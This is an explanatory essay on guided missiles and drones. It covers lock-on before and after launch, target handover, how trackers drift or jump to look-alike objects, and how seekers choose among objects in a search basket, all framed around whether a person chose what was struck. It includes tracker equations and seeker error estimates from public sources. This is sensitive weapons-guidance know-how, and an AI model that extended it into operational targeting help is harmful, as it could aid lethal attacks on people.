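# Lock-on before launch, lock-on after launch, and whether a human chose the object that is struck

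## What a lock is, and three things a person can choose

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb or drone that can change course after launch. An unguided rocket cannot, so its path depends on the aim, the wind and its own small faults. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, an overview of homing missiles from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguishes two kinds of guidance. Under inertial guidance, the weapon flies to a known position on the Earth and tracks its own movement with onboard instruments. Under homing guidance, it carries a sensor that measures where the target is now, and it corrects its course as the measurement changes. Homing lets a weapon hit a target that moves unpredictably.

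The seeker is the sensor and processor in the weapon's nose. It has a lock when it is following one object and steering the weapon towards it. If the seeker already has a lock at release, the launch is lock-on before launch (LOBL). If the weapon leaves without a lock, and a person or the seeker makes one in flight, the launch is lock-on after launch (LOAL). LOBL is the older method, but it was given that name only after LOAL existed. Both abbreviations are now common in the trade, and Lockheed Martin uses both on its product card for the Hellfire II, an anti-tank missile that helicopters carry.

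"Lock-on before launch" and "lock-on after launch" specify only when a weapon locks onto its target. Sometimes a person chooses the target in the first case and a machine chooses it in the second, but often this isn't so, as the steps of an attack show.

### One attack, in order

Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck standing at a crossroads. Somebody has to designate it (mark it for attack), perhaps by placing a crosshair over it in the picture from an aircraft's camera. The mark then has to get from the operator's sight to the weapon, a step called handover. St. John and Hester describe several ways of doing this in *Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements*. Software can match the picture in the operator's sight against the picture from the missile's seeker. The operator can put a crosshair or a box around the object on the video, or the aircraft can send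 the missile a short digital message containing a direction to point in or a position. A box drawn around the truck picks out that truck, while a position records only where the truck was when somebody measured it.

Palumbo divides a missile's flight after release, on a long-range shot, into three phases. The boost phase brings the missile up to speed. During the midcourse phase, it may receive updated target positions from outside. In the terminal phase, the missile's own seeker guides it. The terminal phase can begin tens of seconds before impact, or only a few seconds before.

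Acquisition is when the seeker detects an object and locks onto it. In a lock-on before launch (LOBL) attack, this happens while the weapon is still on its rail or under the wing, whereas in a lock-on after launch (LOAL) attack it happens in flight, sometimes very late. The other steps happen in the same order in both.

From the lock onwards the weapon is tracking. The seeker keeps measuring the direction to the object, and the guidance computer turns those measurements into steering. One of the oldest and commonest steering rules is proportional navigation, in which the weapon turns in proportion to how fast that direction is swinging:

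commanded turn = constant × rate of change of the direction to the target

Two objects are on a collision course when the direction from one to the other stays constant as the distance between them shrinks, so the rule steers the weapon to stop that direction from changing. The rule uses only an angle and takes no account of what the object is, so a weapon locked onto a bus will fly to the bus as accurately as it would have flown to the truck. Separate software, the tracker, is meant to keep the lock on the same object, but it can slip from one object to another.

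The last step is impact, and how much people do between release and impact varies widely. DeMeis (1984), in *Fire-and-forget tactical missiles*, uses "fire-and-forget" for weapons that need no further intervention after firing. The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile of this type, takes about 14 seconds to cover 2,000 metres, according to its U.S. Army manual, *Javelin* (2013). The gunner plays no part during that time. With a laser-guided missile, somebody has to hold a laser spot on the truck while the missile homes on the reflection. Other weapons have a data link, a radio or fibre connection that carries images back to an operator and commands out to the weapon.

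Small drones use the same kind of lock. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a sensor maker's account of its own product, says that with a traditional lock, once somebody has selected and locked a target, the drone flies at it until it hits the target or loses track of it. A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its operator or its own sensor finds something to attack. Nearly all loitering munitions lock after launch because there is usually no target in view at take-off.

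St. John and Hester, who worked for Lockheed Martin, distinguish fire-and-forget from LOBL, though people often confuse the two. An engagement can be fire-and-forget or can keep an operator involved, and in either case the lock can come before or after launch. A laser-guided missile that locks on before launch still needs the laser after launch. AMRAAM, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile, locks on late in a long flight. DeMeis called it a "fire-and-sometimes-forget bird" because the launching aircraft may send it corrections on the way if the target manoeuvres.

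### Why release a weapon that has no lock

If the seeker locks on before launch and the crew can see what it has locked onto, they can check that it is the right truck before they fire. But the truck has to be close enough and visible enough for a sensor that fits inside a missile. St. John and Hester say this is what usually limits LOBL range, because the weapon may be able to fly much further than its seeker can acquire and track a target.

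LOAL removes that limit. In 2003 the Israeli manufacturer Rafael tested its Python-5 air-to-air missile against a target 15 nautical miles away. The missile climbed away using position data from the aircraft's radar. Its seeker came on only when the target was about 5 nautical miles away, so the missile flew most of the distance without a lock.

The other reason for LOAL was the crew's exposure to enemy fire. DeMeis writes that the Maverick air-to-ground missile's narrow seeker view could force a pilot to pop up and turn almost directly at the target before firing, in full view of the guns on the ground. A helicopter crew with a LOAL missile can stay behind trees or a ridge and let the missile climb over. LOAL also suits aircraft that carry their weapons in closed internal bays to stay hard to detect on radar, because the seeker has no view of the target until the missile leaves the bay.

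St. John and Hester write that LOAL is also preferable when many targets are in the area and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) do not require anyone to confirm the target before launch. This reason fits a situation in which any of several vehicles will do, whereas a crew that wants one particular truck may still need LOAL for the geometric reasons of range, cover and internal carriage.

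Locking on after launch was expensive at first. A former US Air Force general told DeMeis that the ability to lock onto a tank after launch had helped make the Wasp missile too expensive, and the programme ended. He thought Maverick, too, would have cost more if it had not locked on before launch. When St. John and Hester later outlined the next generation of tactical missiles, they listed both modes among the things one weapon might have to do.

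### This truck, the truck at the crossroads, any such truck

The person who designates a target may choose a particular object, a place, or a kind of object within an area. An attack on a truck can involve any of these choices, and it may look the same to an observer in each case.

Suppose a drone crew has been following one truck since dawn and knows it by its torn canvas. If they choose that truck, their choice applies to it wherever it goes. If it drives off and an identical truck parks in the same spot, a strike on the second truck hits something they did not choose, even if the weapon worked well. A person can choose a particular group in the same way, so someone who chooses a convoy of four trucks has chosen all four.

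The crew may instead choose a place, such as a crossroads, and the weapon will hit whatever is there when it arrives. American forces call this a "bombs on coordinate" attack. The controller passes precise coordinates, and the aircrew enter them and drop on that point, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site. The alternative is "bombs on target", and *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the US military's doctrine for close air support, covers both. A weapon that flies to coordinates alone needs no seeker and never has a lock. If the target is a bridge or a bunker, choosing the place also chooses the object, because neither moves. But a truck may drive away, and if a bus has since stopped at the same spot, the weapon will hit the bus.

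Finally, the crew can choose a description and an area, such as any truck of that type on a certain stretch of road. Which truck the weapon hits then depends on what is on the road and which vehicle the seeker detects and matches to the description.

In *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, written in 2005, Britton, Manchanda and Salmond of QinetiQ, a British defence research company, expected rules of engagement to change the seeker's task from "engage a valid target" to "engage the nominated target". Any truck of the right type on the road would be valid, but only the one with the torn canvas would be nominated. They also expected forces to use such a weapon only with high confidence that it would do as instructed. The distinction between kind and object doesn't depend on these forecasts, which are weak evidence of what armies went on to demand because the engineers were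 proposing a way to build such seekers.

It also gives a two-part test for any strike. Did a person pick out a particular object, and did the weapon stay on the object it first locked onto? Either part can fail alone. The crew may pick out one truck, and the lock may then slide onto the truck behind it. Or the crew may pick only a type of truck, and the seeker may then track one vehicle perfectly until impact, even though nobody picked that vehicle.

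A person can choose the object that is struck and still choose badly. A crew may follow the truck all morning, convinced that it carries rockets, and kill a family moving house. A person chose that truck and the weapon stayed on it, but the choice was a terrible mistake and possibly a crime. Conversely, a seeker working from a description may lock onto a truck that no person had seen and that is in fact full of ammunition. The test therefore does not settle whether a strike was lawful.

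### When, and who

There are two things to find out about the lock itself: when it happened, and who or what determined which object it was on. The answers vary independently, and the history of one American weapon shows this unusually well.

The Walleye was a television-guided glide bomb that entered service with the US Navy in 1967. *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye* (Parsch, 2002) describes how it worked. A camera in the bomb's nose sent its picture to a screen in the aircraft. The pilot found the target on the screen, locked the picture and released the bomb, and the guidance system kept comparing the current picture with the locked one. The pilot had to fly fairly close to targets that might be heavily defended. To avoid this, a 1975 version added a two-way data link, which let the pilot drop the bomb from out of sight of the target, turn away, watch the bomb's picture and lock on at any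 convenient moment. Often someone in another aircraft locked on instead, because the number of data-link pods was limited. In both versions, a person looked at a television picture and locked on to an object in it.

The laser-guided Hellfire is a simpler example. The missile follows reflected laser light, and Palumbo notes that in such systems target selection rests largely with the source of the beam. According to *TM 1-1520-238-10*, the operator's manual for the Apache helicopter, whether a launch counts as LOBL or LOAL "depends only on when the laser designator is fired". In both cases, whoever holds the laser on the truck has chosen it as the target.

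In other weapons, the seeker's processing selects the object to strike during flight. Defense Update's *Active Radar / Milimeter Wave*, a trade-press page, describes missiles that fly to a location fixed beforehand, switch on their radar, scan, and home on the signal that is expected to be the target. That signal may just be the strongest one in the area. A person chose where the search would start. The seeker's acquisition basket, the set of objects within its reach when the search starts, may hold one candidate or a dozen.

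The seeker can also make the lock before launch, though examples are less clear-cut. The Sidewinder is a short-range missile that homes on heat. In early versions, while the missile was still under the wing, the pilot heard a low growl from the seeker through his headphones, which rose to a whine when the seeker detected a heat source. The pilot pointed the aircraft, and the seeker locked onto something hot in front of it. If the only heat source ahead was a single enemy jet, the pilot had in effect chosen the object by pointing at it. When there were several, pointing did not settle which one the seeker would lock onto, and the pilot could tell little from the whine about which one it had.

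| | Lock before launch | Lock after launch |
|---|---|---|
| **A person settles which object** | Walleye of 1967: the pilot locks the television picture, then releases the bomb | Walleye of 1975: the pilot releases the bomb, then locks the picture over the data link |
| **The seeker's processing settles which object** | Early Sidewinder, with several heat sources in view: the seeker catches one while the missile is still on the aircraft | Radar missile: the seeker switches on near an expected position and homes on the signal that fits |

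The same weapon can belong in different boxes of the table. The laser Hellfire belongs in one or the other of the two upper boxes, depending on when somebody fires the laser, and a Sidewinder shot at a lone jet arguably belongs in the top row. To place a strike in the table, an investigator needs to know what the operator did as well as the missile's type.

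## Locking before launch and holding the lock

A Javelin gunner locks the missile onto the target by hand before launch. Lockheed Martin, which builds the missile with Raytheon, summarizes the sequence in two steps: the gunner places a cursor over the selected target, and the launch unit sends the missile a lock-on-before-launch signal. The gunner does a good deal of looking and judging before these steps.

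### From the sight to the seeker

The gunner uses two heat-sensing cameras. One is the thermal sight in the launch unit, the reusable box he holds to his eye. The other is the missile's seeker.

The gunner starts by looking through the sight, and the U.S. Army's Javelin manual divides this work into four steps. Detection means noticing something, perhaps from dust or a hot exhaust. Classification settles whether it has wheels or tracks, which show up differently because moving parts heat up. Recognition settles whether it is a tank or an armoured personnel carrier. Identification settles whether it is a friend or an enemy, since the enemy may drive the same vehicles as an ally. But according to the manual, a gunner who has only reached recognition "may have enough information to engage the target", so he may fire at a vehicle knowing only that it is a tank. He has still chosen one particular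 tank, though he chose it for its type.

The gunner may not make the choice alone. In the manual's example of a fire command, a leader calls out a BMP (a Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicle) 200 metres to the right of a known reference point. The commander may also have ranked the kinds of vehicle to hit first. The gunner picks out the specific vehicle by putting his sight on it, and if two BMPs are there, he decides which one the order meant.

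Next he switches on the seeker, which needs about 10 seconds to cool to its working temperature. The unit that powers and cools it lasts four minutes. His display changes to the seeker's picture, with four flashing corners, called track gates, which he adjusts until they frame the object. He squeezes and holds a trigger, and flashing crosshairs appear. When the seeker locks, the gates and crosshairs stop flashing. If he dislikes the lock, he can break it and start again. A second trigger launches the missile.

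The manual also has a faster daytime procedure for when time is critical. The gunner doesn't wait for the thermal sight to cool, which takes two and a half to three and a half minutes. He finds the target by eye or through the day sight, which magnifies four times, whereas the thermal sight's narrow view magnifies nine or twelve times depending on the model. He may therefore know less about the vehicle he locks onto, though the lock may be just as firm.

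### What passes at handover

The launch unit's camera is sharper than the seeker's by design. Lyons, Long and Chait (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of the Stinger and Javelin Missile*, a history from the US National Defense University, explain that the gunner needs the sharper picture to tell friend from foe. The seeker, whose detector is a grid of 64 by 64 elements, only has to detect the object after he has done so.

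According to the manual, the seeker's field of view is one degree across. That spans about 35 metres at a range of 2,000 metres, so each element covers a little over half a metre. A seven-metre truck seen from the side is about 13 elements long. At that scale, the seeker would not pick up the torn canvas that might let a drone crew tell one truck from another. In the manual, this loss of detail is acceptable because by then the gunner "already knows what the target is".

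So the missile receives a small patch of the thermal image and the direction to it, but not the gunner's conclusion that the vehicle is hostile or his reasons for thinking so.

Handover can also go wrong after a correct identification. The Javelin's gunner studies the vehicle in one image, then frames it in the seeker's coarser image. If two similar vehicles are parked side by side, he has to find the same one again. But he can see what he has framed, because he locks on using the seeker's image.

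Software does more of this work on some aircraft. The trade-magazine article *Autonomous Weapons* (Haystead, 1992) describes LANTIRN, a targeting pod that US Air Force pilots used in the 1991 Gulf War. The pod tracked a target with its own infrared sensor and handed it automatically to a Maverick missile, while the pilot kept the decision to fire. If the missile locks onto a nearby object instead of the one the pod is tracking, the mistake is made before launch, and the pilot can catch it only by checking the missile's picture as well as the pod's.

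### How a tracker follows an object

Once the Javelin has left its tube, the tracker has to find the framed object again in every new picture. According to Lyons and colleagues, it compares the region the gunner framed with each new picture, using the image, its geometry and its movement. It then updates its reference before the next picture arrives.

Most trackers that work from a stored picture follow a similar loop. The tracker first predicts where the object should be:

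next position = last position + speed and direction × time between frames

It searches only around that point. It slides its stored patch, the template, across the search area and scores how well the two agree at each placement. A common score is a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for no match at all. The placement with the best score becomes the object's new position. Then the tracker blends what it has just found into the template:

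new template = (1 − a) × old template + a × newly found patch

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the template changes.

The tracker has to update the gunner's original image patch during flight because the view of the target changes and the original would soon stop matching. On a 2,000-metre shot in its default mode, the Javelin climbs to about 160 metres and comes down on the roof of a vehicle that the gunner framed from the side. The target also grows in the image. A truck that is 13 elements long on the detector grid at 2,000 metres fills the grid's whole width at about 400 metres, and the missile covers those last 400 metres in roughly three seconds.

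But each update also dilutes the patch that the gunner framed. In a generic tracker with *a* set at 0.1 and 30 frames a second, both numbers invented for the example, that patch makes up 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent, of the template after one second. From then on, the tracker is matching each frame almost entirely against its own recent matches. The missile will hit the object the gunner chose only if none of those matches has moved to something else.

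Trackers differ in what they compare. A contrast tracker separates warm from cool inside the gates and follows the centre of the warm part. It is simple and fast, but it makes little use of shape. A correlation tracker runs the loop above on a pattern of pixels, so it can follow an object that is no brighter than its surroundings, as long as the pattern does not change too quickly.

A learned tracker uses a neural network trained on large amounts of labelled video. The network turns a patch into a list of numbers, called features. With good training, it produces similar lists for two views of the same object even when the pixels look very different. Many of these trackers are "Siamese", meaning they pass the template and the new frame through the same network before comparing them. Some also try to find an object again after it has been out of sight, which is called re-identification. FLIR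 advertises re-identification as the advance of its newer drone lock over "basic visual contrast or template-matching".

### How the lock moves to another object

Suppose the truck drives behind a barn. If the tracker with *a* at 0.1 keeps updating, more than half of its template is barn after seven frames, or about a quarter of a second. A more careful design stops updating when the best score drops and predicts the truck's position until it comes out. That works if the truck keeps its speed. If the driver brakes behind the barn and a car emerges at the predicted moment, the car is the best match in the search area.

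This was a known difficulty when the Javelin was in development. Five years before the first Army unit received the missile, Hammon and Helton (1991), in *Imaging autotracker technology for guided missile systems*, described research for US Army programmes on following partly hidden targets in "dirty battlefield conditions". They also listed the problem of finding a faint target again among heavy clutter.

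The lock can shift to a similar vehicle even when nothing hides the first one. Suppose the truck turns at the crossroads, and its new outline scores 0.80 against the template. A second truck of the same model, still facing the old way, scores 0.85. A tracker that uses only the best score switches to the second truck. Movement helps tell the two apart if they are going in different directions, but trucks in a convoy share a speed and heading and are often the same model.

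A contrast tracker aims at a weighted centre, so a hotter object inside the gates pulls the aim towards it. If a car six metres from the truck appears twice as bright, the centre lies four metres from the truck and only two from the car. The gates then recentre on that point, and the truck may fall outside them. A larger object can have the same effect without being hotter, because it fills more of the frame. For the Javelin, the U.S. Army warns that fires and clutter may cause lock-on problems. It also warns of thermal crossover, when the target and background are so close in temperature that the seeker cannot distinguish them. This can happen at dawn and dusk.

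Lastly, the template can drift even with no rival object nearby. If each match is half an element too far to the left, each new template includes a little more road and a little less truck. After 20 frames the error is 10 elements, most of the length of a truck that was initially 13 elements long, though no single frame contains an obvious mistake. The missile may then hit the road or whatever was next to the truck.

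Locking before launch gives some protection here. If crossover or a nearby fire stops the seeker from locking, the gunner finds out while the missile is still on his shoulder. But he gets no warning about a barn that the truck will reach six seconds after launch.

### What the tracking benchmarks measure

Computer-vision researchers test trackers on benchmarks, collections of video in which people have marked the object's true position. *RAMCT* (2025), a paper on a thermal tracker, uses the usual one-pass test, in which the tracker gets the correct box in the first frame and then runs to the end without help. Its largest test set has 1,400 thermal sequences totaling 600,000 frames and covers 47 kinds of object.

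*Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) introduced DiDi, a video collection that provides a more targeted test for look-alike objects, which researchers call distractors. Its makers thought that many sequences in the established benchmarks had become too easy. In the validation and test videos of those benchmarks, they measured how closely the features at each point in the picture resembled those of the target. They kept a sequence if at least a third of its frames contained something similar enough to count as a distractor. That left 180 sequences with 274,882 frames, or about 1,500 frames each. The sources are general video collections and one set filmed underwater.

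The same paper addresses the problem with a tracker that stores selected earlier frames. The tracker builds on SAM2, a model from Meta that outlines an object and follows it through a video. SAM2 produces several possible outlines for a frame, and when they differ, a distractor is probably present. The tracker uses those differences to choose which frames to keep as anchors. This is more cautious than blending every match into one template, because the tracker treats frames in which two objects look alike as a special case.

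Thermal video lacks colour, which is often the easiest way to tell two people or two cars apart. *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency* (2026) uses a benchmark of 30 sequences showing pedestrians at five city intersections. The benchmark has 9,000 frames at 10 frames a second, so an average sequence lasts 30 seconds, about twice the Javelin's flight time to 2,000 metres. The tracker has to follow many pedestrians at once and keep their identities distinct when they block one another from view. One person's track often breaks into pieces, and software then has to work out which pieces belong together.

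*Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026) reports that the standard drone video datasets contain few sequences with occlusion, although trees and buildings often hide what a drone is following. The researchers therefore drew moving rectangles and other shapes over existing video. This tests whether a tracker can keep its target through a gap in its view, but not the harder case in which a similar vehicle comes out from behind the trees first.

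Some published comparisons show the lock failing. *DCFG* (2025) compares its own thermal tracker with two others on five pedestrian sequences. In three of them, both of the other trackers became inaccurate when distractors (objects similar to the target) appeared. They also lost the target or became inaccurate when the picture was blurred or the pedestrian was about as warm as the background. The comparison was meant to demonstrate the new tracker's strengths, and five sequences are too few to give a failure rate, but they do show that similar objects can make working thermal trackers fail in ordinary street scenes.

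*Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from real flights. A small commercial drone followed a person dressed in black and did not switch to a person in red, even when that person was the only one in view. An older method stopped the drone when its target stayed hidden for too long. Telling black from red is an easy test, and a thermal camera might not have registered the difference. A drone can also stop safely when it loses its target, but a missile that loses its target keeps flying at about 140 metres a second.

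The way researchers score these tests hides part of what matters for a weapon. A standard measure is overlap, the area shared by the tracker's box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. *FGSGT* (2025), another thermal-tracking paper, uses overlap and the distance between the boxes' centres. If a tracker follows the right pedestrian perfectly for the first 270 frames of a 300-frame sequence and then jumps to somebody else, its average overlap is still 90 per cent, which is an excellent score. But a missile guided by that tracker would be following the wrong person at impact, because the impact comes in the last 30 frames.

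Labelling can hide it too. *CST Anti-UAV* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of small drones filmed in infrared, points out that existing infrared datasets label difficulties such as occlusion only for whole sequences, so a low score doesn't show whether the tracker failed when something hid the target.

None of this data comes from combat. The people in these videos are not using smoke or decoys, and the cameras are not diving at them. Every one-pass test also begins with a correct box, so the results exclude mistakes by the gunner. A Javelin sends no pictures back after launch, so there is no video of what its seeker was following in a particular strike, and a benchmark score can't replace that record.

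### One object at release

A lock before launch is evidence that a person picked out a particular object, and it is better evidence than a set of coordinates or a description of a vehicle type would be. When a Javelin gunner fires, the seeker is already following one object, and the gunner put the gates around it. The gunner has seen the seeker lock on and could still have declined to fire. There is no later search in which the seeker might settle on something the gunner never saw.

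Locking before launch doesn't guarantee that the operator knows what he is striking. He may have misidentified the object, as an American Apache crew did in 1991 when they fired on American vehicles. And if he cannot see which object the seeker has locked onto, as with the early Sidewinder, which signalled a lock with a whine, we can infer little about his choice from the timing of the lock.

The situation can also change while the missile is in flight. A Javelin takes 14 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, and in that time a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 140 metres. The truck may pull up beside an ambulance, or its crew may jump out with their hands raised. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, gives the missile a range of 2,500 metres, and a flight that long at the same missile speed would take more than 17 seconds. Some weapons with a video link let an operator call off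 the attack during the flight, but a Javelin gunner cannot, and he may already have taken cover.

In 1986 the Army paid three companies to develop competing missiles, according to Lyons and colleagues. Texas Instruments offered the imaging-infrared seeker that became the Javelin's. Hughes proposed guidance over an optical fibre, which can carry pictures and commands until impact. Ford Aerospace proposed a missile that rides a laser beam, which somebody must keep on the target. The Hughes and Ford designs could have left the gunner some control during the flight, but he would have had to stay at his post. With the Javelin he can move as soon as he has fired, which may save his life.

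I think losing control of a weapon at release doesn't undo a choice made a moment before. A soldier can't recall a bullet or a tank shell, and nobody doubts that he chose what to shoot at. A tank shell crosses 2,000 metres in a second or two, and if the target has moved, the shell carries on towards the place where the crew aimed it. But a missile whose lock has slipped will turn to follow a vehicle that the gunner never chose. The same can happen with a drone that keeps following its target after the radio link fails.

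## Locking after launch by the seeker's own search

A missile launched without a lock has to find its target in flight. If nobody is monitoring it over a data link, it has only the information the crew gave it, usually the target's position, speed and direction, and some description of what to look for. Its seeker has to use this information to select one object. Whether that is the object a person chose depends on how old the information is by then and what else is nearby.

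### A search that goes perfectly

The AGM-114L, or Longbow Hellfire, carries a small radar in its nose, unlike the laser-guided Hellfire. According to the U.S. Army's handbook entry *Longbow Hellfire* (2005), a larger radar on the mast of an Apache helicopter first locates vehicles, sorts them into classes and ranks them. The missile then flies out on inertial guidance before switching to its own radar. Both radars use waves a few millimetres long, which work in weather and smoke that would block a camera or a laser.

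The crew doesn't have to see the vehicle. According to the U.S. Army's field manual *Attack Reconnaissance Helicopter Operations* (2007), the mast radar cannot distinguish friend from enemy, except for air-defence weapons, because a separate receiver on the helicopter identifies their radar signals. An Apache without the mast radar can also fire using data from one that has it. So a gunner who accepts a target from the screen has picked out one object, but he may know only its class, position and speed.

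For a nearby or moving target, the missile normally locks on before launch, according to *Boeing/Lockheed Martin (Rockwell/Martin Marietta) AGM-114 Hellfire*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles. For a distant, stationary target, the helicopter launches the missile toward the target, and the missile locks on in flight.

St. John and Hester describe how such a flight would go if nothing were wrong with the data. The missile estimates the target's current position from its reported position and velocity. If a truck was driving east at 10 metres a second when the radar measured it, the missile calculates that it will be 200 metres further east after 20 seconds. The missile steers for that moving point using its gyroscopes and accelerometers. Once the truck is within the seeker's detection range, the seeker starts searching, with the truck in the middle of its view. Software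 picks the truck out from the background and locks on. The missile then homes as it would after any other lock.

In this perfect case the missile hits the truck that the gunner chose, though nobody sees what the seeker has locked onto.

### How the error grows

St. John and Hester list four sources of error. The sensor measures the target's position and velocity with some error. The missile and the helicopter are slightly out of line, because the sensor and the missile sit on different parts of the aircraft with many mechanical joints between them. The missile's own navigation drifts. The target may also speed up, brake or turn.

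Some of these errors stay the same size during the flight, while others grow. If the radar places the truck 30 metres too far north, the missile will search too far north by the same amount however long it flies. But if the radar overstates the truck's speed by 2 metres a second, the predicted position is off by 10 metres after 5 seconds and 80 metres after 40. The error from a misalignment grows with distance, and one degree puts the missile about 140 metres off at 8 kilometres.

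Relying on another aircraft or a ground observer to spot the target adds more errors. The spotter and the shooter may each be slightly wrong about their own position and heading, and passing the data between them takes time.

To find out which errors matter most, St. John and Hester adapted a simulation of the Longbow Hellfire. They ran it 100 times for each combination of conditions, with random errors in each run, and recorded how far off the seeker was pointing when it came within range of the target. The missile's navigation added very little error, even on launches from 15 kilometres, because such flights are too short for its instruments to drift much. The missile generally arrived close to where the data sent it, but the target was somewhere else. The results depended mainly on how well the sensor had measured the target, how much time had passed since, and how far and how fast the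 seeker could search.

In St. John and Hester's simulation, the optical sensor wobbled slightly, and the software mistook this for movement of the target. The missile therefore searched some way down the road for a truck that was parked. The simulated radar avoided this error because its software treated any very low speed as zero. St. John and Hester thought the fault would be easy to fix, and later studies confirmed this.

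A shorter detection range makes the target harder to find. In the simulation, each extra kilometre of flight before acquisition added about 5 seconds, during which the errors kept growing. The angle the seeker has to search also widens as the missile gets closer. Suppose a truck might be 300 metres to one side of the predicted point when the missile is 6 kilometres away. The seeker has to look about 3 degrees off centre to find it. If the seeker can't detect the truck until it is 1 kilometre away, the missile flies for another 25 seconds, and at 10 metres a second the truck may go a further 250 metres. It could then be 29 degrees off centre, with about 5 seconds left before impact.

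The simulation also covered launches from 12 to 18 kilometres at targets that somebody else had spotted. In the best case, the spotter was 5 kilometres from the target and the missile launched 2 seconds after detection. In the worst case, the spotter was 10 kilometres away with a poorer sensor, and the missile launched 30 seconds after detection. St. John and Hester compared four candidate seekers. Against a parked target in the best case, the seekers could search faster than the error grew, except one short-range type at the longest launch range. Against a moving target in the worst case, only one of the four could.

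These results concern whether the seeker can cover enough ground to find the target. They do not include other vehicles, although a seeker that covers more ground will also find more of them.

### What is in the basket

St. John and Hester call the area where the target might be the "error basket". The acquisition basket depends instead on the seeker's reach. If the acquisition basket is too small, the target may be outside it, and the seeker will find nothing or find something else. If it is very large, it includes objects too far away to be the target. Software can ignore detections outside a set distance from the predicted point, but somebody has to choose that distance. A generous margin for a truck that may have turned off the road also includes traffic on the next road.

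The gunner picks out one object, but the missile is given an area to search. If the truck is on a desert track with nothing else resembling a vehicle for kilometres, this makes no difference to what the missile hits. If the truck is in a lorry park, the gunner's choice may determine little more than which lorry park the missile searches. American policy on autonomous weapons uses the same idea of a search area, or "basket", and relies on operators' procedures to make it likely that only chosen targets are in it.

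A crew with a good view of the basket can check it before firing, but their knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as the missile leaves. A bus that was a kilometre away at launch can be inside the basket when the seeker switches on.

### How a seeker picks one object

A seeker that detects several objects needs a rule for choosing among them. Manufacturers rarely publish a particular missile's rule, and real software may combine several. Four simple rules could each select a different object: the seeker could take the object nearest to the predicted point, the one with the strongest radar return, the first one it finds that is good enough, or the one that best matches a stored description.

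In the example below, the crew chose a truck driving towards a crossroads. The driver then braked, so the truck is 180 metres from the predicted point. All the numbers are invented and were picked so that the rules give different results.

| Object in the basket | Distance from predicted point | Radar return, compared with the chosen truck | Place in the scan | Match with stored description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
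| The truck the crew chose | 180 m | 1.0 | third | 0.78 |
| Parked car | 40 m | 0.3 | fourth | 0.35 |
| Bus, seen from the side | 120 m | 1.6 | second | 0.55 |
| Tractor with a trailer | 250 m | 0.8 | first | 0.60 |
| Another truck of the same model | 220 m | 0.9 | fifth | 0.83 |

The nearest object is the parked car. Choosing the nearest object works well when the target has kept to its course, but badly when it has braked or turned.

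The bus returns the strongest radar echo. An echo's strength depends on the object's size, shape and material, and on the angle at which the waves strike it. A flat metal side facing the seeker can return a stronger echo than a more important object seen end-on.

If the seeker takes the first object that scores above 0.5, it locks onto the tractor because the scan started on that side. If the scan had started on the other side, the result might have been different. Britton and colleagues contrast their design with earlier ones in which the seeker assessed each object only as it came into view.

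The best match is the second truck, which is the same model as the first and stands at an angle closer to the stored description. Choosing the best match excludes the car, the bus and the tractor. But a description of a model fits every truck of that model, so a better description doesn't necessarily help the seeker find the right one.

Software can also rank objects by kind. Engineers who developed an experimental infrared seeker for the Hellfire around 1980 considered a version that would search after launch, sort what it found into classes and give some classes priority. If tanks ranked above trucks, such a seeker would lock onto a tank even if the crew had chosen a truck.

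### Matching the whole scene

Britton and colleagues wanted a seeker that would attack the nominated vehicle even when similar ones were nearby. Their solution was to give the missile a description of the target and its surroundings.

An aircraft first takes a radar picture of the area. Software turns it into a list of objects, each with a position, a size and an estimate of how uncertain those measurements are. One object is marked as the target, and others may be marked as objects to avoid. The missile receives the list before launch or in flight. When it arrives, its own radar scans the area and produces a second list. The software then estimates how likely each object on the first list is to be the same as each object on the second. The missile heads for the object most likely to be the marked target.

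This method works despite some errors that would make the nearest-object rule fail. If the missile's navigation is off by 100 metres, every object appears shifted 100 metres in the same direction, but the distances between objects stay the same, so a truck parked 30 metres behind a bus still appears 30 metres behind it. The surroundings also help when two vehicles look alike. Britton and colleagues' seeker could measure an object's size only to within 1 or 2 metres, so a 7-metre truck and an 8-metre truck would be hard to tell apart by length.

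In their example scene, several vehicles stand near a line of trees, including a T-72 tank, a Scud missile launcher and an SA-8, a Soviet-designed air-defence vehicle. The software correctly chose the SA-8, which was the marked target. This shows that the method can work, but a single scene selected by the developers does not show how often it fails.

With this method, the missile has to scan the whole area before it chooses, so the seeker needs a long range, and the missile must still be able to turn towards an object at the near edge. The seeker has to detect the marked target nearly every time. If it fails to do so, the software can in principle work out where the target should be from the objects around it, but the engineers preferred to avoid that complication. The seeker must also produce few false detections, since these make the match harder. If vehicles have moved since the aircraft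 took its picture, the two lists no longer have the same pattern.

The software also gives a measure of confidence in its choice. Britton and colleagues suggested that rules of engagement could include this measure as a factor in the final decision to attack. On a missile with no link to a person, somebody would have to set the required level before launch, and the missile would have to abort its attack if no object reached that level. This safeguard matters because the software finds the "most likely" object only by comparing those on its list, so if the truck has driven away, one of the remaining vehicles is still the best match.

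### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the age of the report and the traffic around the target affect the chance of hitting the right vehicle. All its numbers are invented.

A truck can move at 10 metres a second, and a sensor last reported its position 30 seconds before the seeker starts to search. The truck may have turned off in any direction, so it could be anywhere within 300 metres of where the sensor saw it. Call this radius *r*. The area also contains look-alikes, meaning objects that the seeker can't tell apart from the truck, at a density of *d* per square kilometre. The expected number of look-alikes in the circle is

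m = d × π × r²

If they are scattered at random, the chance that there are none at all is

e^(−m)

Suppose the seeker picks at random among the objects it cannot tell apart. With one look-alike in the circle, the chance that it picks the truck is one in two. With two it is one in three, and so on. Averaging over all the possible numbers of look-alikes gives

chance of picking the truck = (1 − e^(−m)) / m

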